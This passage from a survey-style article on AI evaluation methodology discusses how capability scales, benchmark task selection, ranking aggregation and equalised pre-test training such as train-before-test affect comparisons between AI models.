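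The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another. This matters less when comparing two systems, because if all the human times are too long by the same factor, both horizons are too long by that factor and their ratio is still right. Errors that grow with the length of the task would not cancel.

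### Are the steps on the scale equal?

A scale can rank systems correctly and still give the wrong distances between them. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that this is true of both the Epoch index and time horizons, because the curve that researchers assume determines the distances, rather than the data.

If three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark, a logistic curve with a slope of 1 puts their capabilities at 0, 1 and 2, so the two improvements are the same size. METR tried a different S-shaped curve, the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. It puts the models at 0, 0.88 and 2.53, which makes the second improvement nearly twice as large as the first. If capability rose in proportion to the score, the second improvement would be only two-thirds as large as the first. All three approaches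 rank the models in the same order.

Adding more benchmarks helps, since the same capability values then have to fit many sets of scores. But Lewis points out that this determines the distances between those values only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifts and stretches. Going from 22% to 37% on any benchmark would have to represent as much progress as going from 88% to 95%. Lewis doubts this in principle and says that in practice the benchmarks fit the curve to varying degrees.

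There are two ways to address this problem, each with a drawback. One is to drop the assumption of a common shape and use Mokken scaling, which only requires that more capable systems do better. This ranks the systems but gives no meaningful distances between them. The other is to use only tasks with the same discrimination, which gives a Rasch model. Distances then have a definite meaning, because each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. But the scale measures the odds of answering these particular questions correctly, and equal steps on it may not be equal steps in mathematical or programming ability.

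Lewis uses an example to argue that time horizons don't escape the problem, even though hours have a true zero and equal units. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase from this minor version change would be a bigger advance than all the progress in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

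The example depends on a very uncertain number. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. At the lower end, the gain over the estimate for Opus 4.5 would be about 25 minutes. Lewis acknowledges the wide intervals, and says that on the 80% horizon the step is only 40% as large as all the earlier gains combined. Still, any exponential trend eventually produces examples like this, so better data wouldn't remove the difficulty.

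Taking the logarithm does remove it. The step from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, about a fifth of the 6.2 doublings from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 293. Lewis thinks the logarithm is closer to what people mean by capability, because the time humans need seems to rise steeply as tasks get harder for them. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired professionals on tasks taken from METR's codebase, but few people would call them ten times better at programming. However, employers pay for labour by the hour, so unlogged hours may be the better scale for estimating how much work a system could take over.

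Defenders of these scales can make two points. First, the order of the models holds up even if the distances between them are in doubt. Lewis calculates that the Epoch index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks on it, and concedes that a different curve would mostly change the fine detail. Second, the two scales agree more closely than one would expect if the distances were arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their capability values to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the others. They report an R² of 0.85, meaning the line accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizon. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test. On the fitted line, one more unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long, and the yearly gain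 of 0.55 units corresponds to a doubling about every four months.

This is good evidence that the index measures something that carries over to long software tasks, but weaker evidence about distances on the scale. Both methods assume a logistic curve, so they could share a distortion. Lewis suspects they do, because both show progress speeding up in 2024, roughly where newer tests that separate current models more sharply take over from older ones. Lewis says the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive.

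Nguyen and Fithian test the distances more directly. They assume a common slope, as in a Rasch model, but estimate from the data how difficulty for AI systems rises with human time. METR assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. This is about right over most of the range, but between roughly 2 and 30 minutes difficulty hardly rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's assumption did, mostly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. But when they plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of their horizons, and rescaled the units, they got almost exactly METR's original chart. The flat stretch is short, and each ability estimate uses a model's results on all the tasks. So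 METR's chart may be a decent picture of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are off.

Unequal steps on the scale don't affect comparisons between exactly matched systems. They matter when researchers can't find matched systems and instead adjust statistically for a gap in capability, because the adjustment depends on the size of the gap. Claims that progress is speeding up also depend on the size of gaps, and the data constrain such claims less than the charts suggest. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four different trends to the time-horizon results and finds that they describe the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

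### Where one number fails

Even a perfectly measured single scale would be of limited use if capability had more than one dimension. On a single scale, if scores on every benchmark rise with capability, a system that leads on one benchmark should lead on all of them, apart from noise. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software, which seems to break this rule, though Fable's three-point lead is small enough that some of it could be noise.

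Ho and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in their residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, and some of the rest was systematic. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability value predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised more for code and Google more for multimodal tasks. If they are right, two models from different companies could have the same capability value because a strength in one area offsets a weakness in another.

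The gaps between domains can be far larger than that. METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A model with a ten-hour horizon on software tasks might therefore have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes on visual computer use.

Putting humans on the same scale makes the problem worse. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as the original ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and a single capability value per test-taker cannot produce both.

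A 2026 extension of the Epoch index therefore gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one, and includes nine groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the predicted score is

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where the θs are the abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights, d is its difficulty and g is the score from guessing. To see what this changes, consider just two abilities and no guessing. A person has abilities of 3 and 0, a model has 0 and 3, and every benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5. On a benchmark that depends only on the first ability, the person scores 82% and the model 18%. On one that depends only on the second, the scores are the other way round. And on a benchmark that weights both abilities at one half, each scores exactly 50%. Anyone who saw only this last result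 would call them matched.

The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most. They are fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The version with four axes predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. On this version, as of August 2026, the leading models ranked above every human group in scientific knowledge. On GPQA's hardest subset, the best model scored 95% and experts in the relevant field scored 81%. In agentic capabilities, the leading models were about level with a skilled generalist. They trailed every human group on legacy QA, but this means little because nobody had run them on the benchmarks that define that axis.

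The extra axes need far more data than exists. The table of test-takers and benchmarks was 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker, and many different combinations of abilities and weights explained those scores equally well. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The researchers made the runs consistent by assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that a new model in a family is probably better than the one before it. The second assumption can raise the estimate for a new model that has hardly any scores of its own.

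Even then, four of the ten runs converged on a different solution that fitted the data just as well. In those four, the leading models were still below the average human in fluid intelligence, while in the other six they had probably passed that level.

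## Choosing the reference tasks

Two systems that tie on a set of coding problems may score very differently on a set of reading questions. A matched comparison therefore applies only to the reference tasks, and evaluators need reasons for the tasks they choose and the weight they give each one.

### Including every possible task

One way to avoid choosing is to include everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined the intelligence of an agent as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a sum over all environments μ that a computer could simulate:

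Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent π is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment μ is a task in the broadest sense, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and it is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit program.

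Some environments have to count more than others, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best guess. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complex polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligent guesser wouldn't choose it. With these weights, agents that make the simpler guess do better on average. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low Υ, since it could only play chess, which is a rather complex task.

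Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition, not a practical test. Program length also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, and this is a worse problem for comparing agents. Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language, since a task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another.

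Any such machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by a limited number of bits. But a few bits can change the weights a lot. Suppose a maze takes 10 bits and a card game 20 bits on one machine, and the reverse on another. The maze then counts 1,024 times as much as the card game on the first machine and 1/1,024 as much on the second. An agent that can only solve the maze therefore scores higher than one that can only play the card game on the first machine, and lower on the second. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

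Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given the same weights over environments. AIXI has the highest possible Υ if the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine. Leike and Hutter then defined an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They similarly showed that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

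*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with pure prediction, where using a different machine changes the total number of errors by only a constant. A predictor is shown the right answer after every guess, so it can recover from a bad start. An agent that expects disaster from an action may never try it and so never learn that the expectation was wrong.

These machines are contrived, but excluding them would require a good definition of a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found one. One proposal was to allow only machines with short translators to and from some trusted machine, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine. So using Υ still involves choosing tasks, but indirectly, through the choice of machine, whose effect on the weights is much harder to see.

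### Weighting by the difficulty of the solution

*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) objects that weighting each environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)) also makes a few simple environments count too much. Most evaluators would want hard tasks to count at least as much as easy ones.

A complex task isn't necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter themselves described an environment with a complicated structure in which the reward is always at its maximum. Its shortest description is long, but an agent can succeed by doing nothing. Hernández-Orallo therefore proposed defining a task's difficulty as the complexity of the simplest policy that gets an acceptable result. The idea came from the C-test, in which people continue sequences of letters. In that test, a task's complexity and its difficulty coincide, because the shortest program that generates a sequence also solves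 it.

The total score is then a sum over levels of difficulty h:

score = Σ w(h) × (average result on tasks of difficulty h)

This separates how much each level of difficulty counts from which tasks represent it, two decisions that the universal formula combines, but it doesn't settle either. Suppose system A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it, while system B solves 60% of tasks at every level from 1 to 10. If the test covers levels 1 to 5 equally, A leads by 100% to 60%. If it covers levels 1 to 10 equally, B leads by 60% to 50%. Which result is more useful depends on whether the evaluator cares more about reliability on easy tasks or some success on hard ones. Someone also has to decide what counts as an acceptable result, and the length of a policy still depends on the reference machine.

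### How rankings move with the selection

Real benchmarks contain a limited number of tasks that somebody chose. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested how much that choice mattered, using the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. They averaged each model's scores over every possible subset of tasks and ranked the models again each time. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orders for the top three places. The number of different orders probably overstates the problem, because dropping half of a benchmark is a drastic change and models with nearly equal scores swap places easily, but six different winners is still a lot.

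*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varies the mix of questions instead. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions. A language model labelled each question by subject, required skill and cultural focus, and 87% of the subject labels checked were right. About 65% of the English questions were outside their benchmark's stated subjects. Benchmarks with similar aims also had quite different contents. More than half of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, were about the humanities and social sciences, compared with about a quarter in Chatbot Arena, where users ask whatever they like. The Korean version of MMLU is 76% science and technology, so a model may do worse on it than on the English version because of the subjects rather than the language.

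To measure the effect on scores, the researchers drew test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, matched to the subject mix of MixEval (another general benchmark), and matched to that of Chatbot Arena. They repeated this 100 times and tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread in a model's accuracy across the four mixes | 3.4 points | 5.0 points |
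| Largest spread for any model | 5.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Comparisons in which a model's ranks differed significantly between two mixes | 53% | 54% |

The result in the last row is less dramatic than it seems, because 100 repetitions are enough to detect a small shift in a model's average rank. Part of the spread in accuracy comes from some mixes being easier for every model, which needn't change the ranking. The comparison of pairs matters more for matching. Among pairs of models within 5 points of each other in overall English accuracy, the median gap was 1.2 points. When each pair's gap was measured in every subject and then averaged, the median was 4.7 points. Many pairs that look matched on one mix would therefore no longer be matched on another.

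An evaluator can choose the mix to suit a particular use. For an English legal chatbot, the researchers selected questions that combined legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B then came first, ahead of the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which led on the balanced mix. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two models stayed the same, but two of the next three changed.

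### Tasks as voters

A benchmark with many tasks resembles an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the systems. The theory of voting, known as social choice theory, then shows what any method of combining the rankings has to give up. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least two voters and three candidates, no method that uses only the voters' rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

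- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- No single voter always determines the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on any other candidate.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show which conditions fail for two common methods. Their voters are metrics such as accuracy and speed, but the arithmetic is the same when the voters are tasks. With pairwise majority, A beats B if more voters rank A above B than the reverse. This can go round in a circle, as it did for three models on MMLU's questions about formal logic:

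| | Accuracy | Speed | Shortness of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two metrics to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. There is no consistent ranking to report.

Mean win rate, which is the share of competitors a system beats on each task, averaged over tasks, avoids circles. But it fails Arrow's last condition, because adding a competitor can change the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on the world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and shortness, a method closely related to mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude, Claude dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although the results of those three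 models had not changed.

Such failures are easy to find but not typical. The researchers searched through sets of three metrics and found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Yet across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time. The ranking was always consistent when the voters were three versions of accuracy, and in 81% of cases when they were one version of accuracy and two measures of efficiency.

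Arrow's theorem rules out only a method that works for *every* combination of rankings. Pairwise majority can satisfy the other four conditions if the rankings have enough structure. With an odd number of voters, it is enough that the systems can be placed in a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each voter has one favourite and ranks systems lower the further they are from it on either side. By analogy, pairwise majority should rarely violate these conditions when the tasks all test roughly the same ability, and is more likely to when they mix coding, images and conversation.

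The theorem doesn't apply to averaging raw scores, because an average uses the size of each gap and not just the order. Adding a third system can't change which of two others has the higher average. But the evaluator has to decide how much a point on one task is worth on another, and normalisation only partly solves this problem.

### How many tasks decide first place

The method of combining scores also affects how many tasks someone would have to influence to change the winner. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) ask how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it first. This has the same mathematical form as the problem of bribing voters to move a candidate up their rankings. They use this to prove that, if no models tie on a task, finding the smallest set of tasks is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known algorithm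 solves every large case efficiently.

This protects less than it may seem to, since NP-hardness is about the worst case. For two actual benchmarks, the researchers calculated the exact minimum number of tasks, assuming that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else. The table shows the result for the median model.

| Method | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
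|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 subjects (28%) | 13 tasks (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The average is easy to raise because large gains on a few tasks can make up for small deficits everywhere else. If a model trails the leader by an average of 10 points across 57 subjects, it needs 570 points in total to catch up. It can gain them on ten subjects if it has 60 points of room for improvement on each. Mean win rate limits how much any one subject can contribute.

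These figures are for a typical model, and a strong one needs much less. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could rank first by average score with perfect results on five or fewer subjects. The assumptions favor the developer, since training on leaked questions may help only partly and may make the model worse elsewhere. Even if nobody cheats, the ranking can depend on a handful of tasks, because honestly choosing five different subjects could have a similar effect.

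No method is best on every count. HELM, the evaluation suite that supplied the MMLU results, began with mean win rate because its tasks used different metrics. Its new edition switched to average scores in 2025, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list. The switch made the ranking easier to manipulate, by the measure in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*

### When the benchmarks follow the models

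The set of reference tasks changes over time, and the systems being tested influence how it changes. To avoid floor and ceiling effects, designers look for tasks that distinguish among current models and those expected soon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls this endogeneity, meaning that the measuring instrument depends partly on what it measures.

A scale of "general" capability can gradually become biased towards whatever new models do well. Suppose a new generation of models improves by 10 points on reasoning tasks and by 2 points on everything else. If the two categories count equally, the average rises by 6 points. If designers have meanwhile added so many reasoning benchmarks that reasoning makes up 80% of the total, the average rises by 8.4 points, so the same improvement looks 40% larger.

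Lewis suspects that a similar effect distorts both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons in 2024, when progress appears to speed up on both. Models trained to reason step by step appeared that year, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Testing reasoning models on reasoning tasks would make them look better on a general scale, even if their rate of progress in other areas hadn't changed.

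For the index, the main evidence is that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. The ratio is about 2 without a statistical correction that pulls all the slopes towards zero. If the scale had turned, the fitting procedure would estimate higher capability for new models and steeper slopes for new benchmarks. Lewis also looks at Epoch's own checks. The speed-up appears in a subset of mathematics benchmarks, most of them recent and highly discriminating, but not on WeirdML, a single benchmark with lower discrimination.

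For time horizons, the explanation depends on how METR built its original task set. The shortest quarter of the tasks are mostly single steps of software work, and most of the others are longer projects. Progress speeds up around the point where models have mastered the single steps. Longer projects should separate models more sharply, because small differences in reliability compound with each step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step project 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like a sudden acceleration once longer projects make up most of what is left to solve.

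But the evidence also fits a real acceleration. New benchmarks may discriminate better, in which case the slopes in Epoch's formula correctly account for the difference and the capability estimates are right. Older benchmarks could also seem to discriminate less because most of the tested models are recent and score near the top. Lewis raises both possibilities and admits that the split at 2024 was ad hoc. Lewis did not test the older or newer benchmarks on their own, expecting such sparse data to hide any change of trend.

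The arrival of reasoning models is also an obvious reason to expect a real jump. The turning scale is a plausible rival explanation, but we can't distinguish between them with the existing data. A better test would be to run the models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tasks, with enough easy and hard ones for both groups.

### Requirements for a reference set

A reference set should contain only tasks within reach of every system in the comparison, meaning that each system can receive the input, can give an answer in the required form, and has some chance of both success and failure. On the C-test, people rarely solved sequences of difficulty 8 or more, so adding many harder ones would mainly have produced a floor effect.

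Missing abilities are harder to handle. Lewis reports that Epoch's index leaves out vision benchmarks for models that can't process images. Scoring these models zero would treat lack of vision as lack of intelligence, much like giving a blind person a standard IQ test without assistance. But leaving the tasks out gives them scores that ignore a real limitation. For a matched comparison, it is probably best to use only tasks that all the systems can attempt, and to report separately which abilities this excludes.

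The evaluator should also state the weights, ideally before seeing the results. Even an unweighted average implies weights. For example, a benchmark with 400 algebra questions and 100 geometry questions gives algebra four times the influence of geometry. If the comparison is for a particular use, the weights can follow how often each kind of task comes up in that use. If the comparison is of general capability, no set of weights is uniquely right, so the evaluator should choose several plausible ones.

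The last requirement is to rank the systems again under those other weights. Suppose systems A and B tie at 80% on a mathematics test that weights algebra and geometry equally, but A scores 90% on algebra and 70% on geometry, while B scores 75% and 85%.

| Weight on algebra | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78% | 81% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 82% | 79% |

If any weight between 40% and 60% is reasonable, A and B are matched only to within 3 points, and a later finding that depends on a smaller difference isn't reliable. If both had scored 80% on algebra and 80% on geometry, their totals would have been equal under any of these weights. Matching systems on each kind of task is therefore safer than matching them on the total alone.

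Resampling the questions is a useful further check, because a ranking can also depend on which questions were on the test. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues did this for rankings by accuracy, speed and answer length that were already consistent. On average, the winner stayed the same in 87% of samples and the complete ranking in 76%. When there is no consistent ranking, they suggest checking whether one system still beats every other. If none does, the evaluator can report the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Forty gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had no consistent ranking but had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 could be narrowed to a smaller group.

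## Giving systems equal preparation before testing them

A test is unfair if one system has practised that kind of task far more than another, even if the tasks are well chosen. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this practice "training on the test task". It differs from leakage, in which the test's own questions end up in the training data. A developer can train a model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions without breaking any rule, and the model may get better at multiple choice. But a higher score on a multiple-choice history test then doesn't show that the model knows more history.

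Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark indirectly, by trying different mixtures of training data and keeping the one that gives the best score. Outsiders can rarely check how a model was prepared. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* found that only 9 of the 30 models it examined had public information on how far their training data overlapped with test data. Even that information would not reveal training on questions that are similar to the test questions but not the same.

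Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore give every model the same additional practice before scoring it, rather than trying to detect or forbid practice. This method is now known as train-before-test.

### Training every model on the same data

The researchers tested 56 base models, which developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them a little further, using the same data for every model, and tested them again. The data were about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Each model went through the data three times.

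Models given the same extra training can still differ in total practice. If system A has already seen 100,000 practice questions and system B has seen 500, another 100,000 each brings them to 200,000 and 100,500. The method relies on practice having diminishing returns, so that after enough of it, A's head start should hardly matter. This is why the researchers require the extra training to be "sufficient" as well as equal.

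They then compared older and newer models that had used the same amount of computation in training, with the formula

accuracy = k × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is the training computation, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing, and k is how fast it rises from there. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. Before fine-tuning, θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After fine-tuning, it was small and not statistically significant on either. The older models gained much more from fine-tuning, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

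To check this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies' advantage was slightly larger than the newer models' advantage, and it disappeared when both groups got further training.

Another check changed only the format of the questions. ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally don't list the answer options for the model. The evaluator instead calculates which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this scoring. When the researchers listed the options and had the model pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the options weren't listed. Memorised questions can't easily explain this, since the questions were the same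 in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

After fine-tuning, models trained with more computation still scored higher, but the rankings changed by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. The improvement in the best accuracy for a given amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its original size. The comparison leaves out a practical advantage of newer models, which are often smaller for the same training computation and so cheaper to run. For example, Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B. The study also covers only open models released by mid-2024, so it doesn't measure how much of the progress since then is due to practice.

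### Agreement between rankings

If unequal practice distorts scores differently on each benchmark, equal practice should make the benchmarks' rankings more alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model for every benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and used separate validation questions to choose the settings for each.

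They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

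A single underlying factor also accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, compared with 70% before. Some apparent differences in models' strengths may therefore come from differences in practice. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the factor rose with training computation. Any two reasonable tests will rank a very large model above a tiny one, so consistent rankings among models of similar size would be stronger evidence of a common factor. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple choice, so the result may not extend to long, multi-step tasks.

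Much of the models' order was there before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone did not create the agreement. Before fine-tuning the models, Zhang and colleagues ranked them by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings made after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For models already tuned to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51, probably because that tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

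### When the result depends on the training data

Train-before-test needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. Extra training also doesn't reliably correct for leaked questions. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, researchers trained small models on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics test. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's separate training set then raised or lowered the test score, depending on how much of the test had leaked.

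On reasoning tasks, an evaluator could also change the result of a comparison by choosing different training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Part of the variation may come from the small amount of training, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 600,000 examples for mathematics.

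Wang and Heckel propose to prepare models on the benchmark's own questions, without using the answers. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has two steps:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer and gets a reward for each correct attempt. This teaches it what kind of response the test requires.
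2. The model answers each of the benchmark's questions 32 times. The most common answer counts as correct, and every attempt that gave it earns a reward.

If 20 of the 32 attempts give the answer 12, training reinforces 12 even if the right answer is 15. The second step therefore works only if the model is already right fairly often. On a test of medical diagnosis, a small model that skipped the first step learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time.

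Using a different example in the first step changed the MATH500 score by less than one point. Comparing this with the 16 points isn't quite fair, because the second step used the same questions every time, while the fine-tuning data came from entirely different sources. On GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a large dataset. The method is unsuitable for tasks such as writing code, where correct answers rarely match word for word.

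The method greatly reduced the gaps between base models and versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. For seven-billion-parameter Qwen models, an average gap of 27 points on mathematics almost disappeared. The table shows the percentage scores of a Llama base model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning.

| | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | OlympiadBench before | OlympiadBench after |
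|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuned version | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task. The near-zero scores suggest that the base model had trouble with the form of the test, since it could hardly have learned so much mathematics from one solved problem and its own guesses. But the "before" scores come from the original papers, so some of the change may be due to different testing conditions. A more serious problem is that the second step is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced the fine-tuned version. If that training improves reasoning, it would improve the base model's reasoning too, and the gap would close even though the original gains were real.

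One group, DeepSeek's distilled models, was trained on the answers of a much stronger model. It kept its lead over the base models after equal preparation, so its advantage probably isn't just familiarity.

### Instructions, examples and answer format

Many commercial developers don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, so evaluators often have to prepare models through the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Erkan, writing for the company Aleph Alpha, describes a method between the two, which freezes the model and trains only ten "soft-prompt" vectors, lists of numbers that replace written instructions. This takes about a minute and a half for a seven-billion-parameter model, but it requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't help with closed models either.

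Ordinary examples can make a large difference. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, re-examined earlier work by Lakretz and colleagues in which people handled nested sentences more reliably than language models. In the hardest kind, a sentence might begin "The actors that the boy near the sisters", and the model has to continue with "greets" rather than "greet". The people first did 40 practice trials and received feedback after every trial, whereas the models received no instructions or examples.

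Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, a few correct sentences to read first. They were simpler than the hardest test sentences and used different vocabulary. In the hardest condition, the model's error rate fell from 92% with no examples to 19% with two and 16% with eight. With two examples, it made fewer errors than people in every condition. Eight examples without nesting were also enough for it to outperform people, so the examples probably didn't teach the model the grammar. Lampinen thinks they mainly signalled that correct grammar was expected, which isn't a given for a model trained on internet text.

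Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that when people first saw the hardest sentences after their practice, they were not clearly better than chance. This is weak evidence, because there were only 55 participants, and the comparison still isn't exact, because the people read Italian and the model read English. The result casts doubt on the claim that people are better at this task, but it is not strong evidence that models are better.

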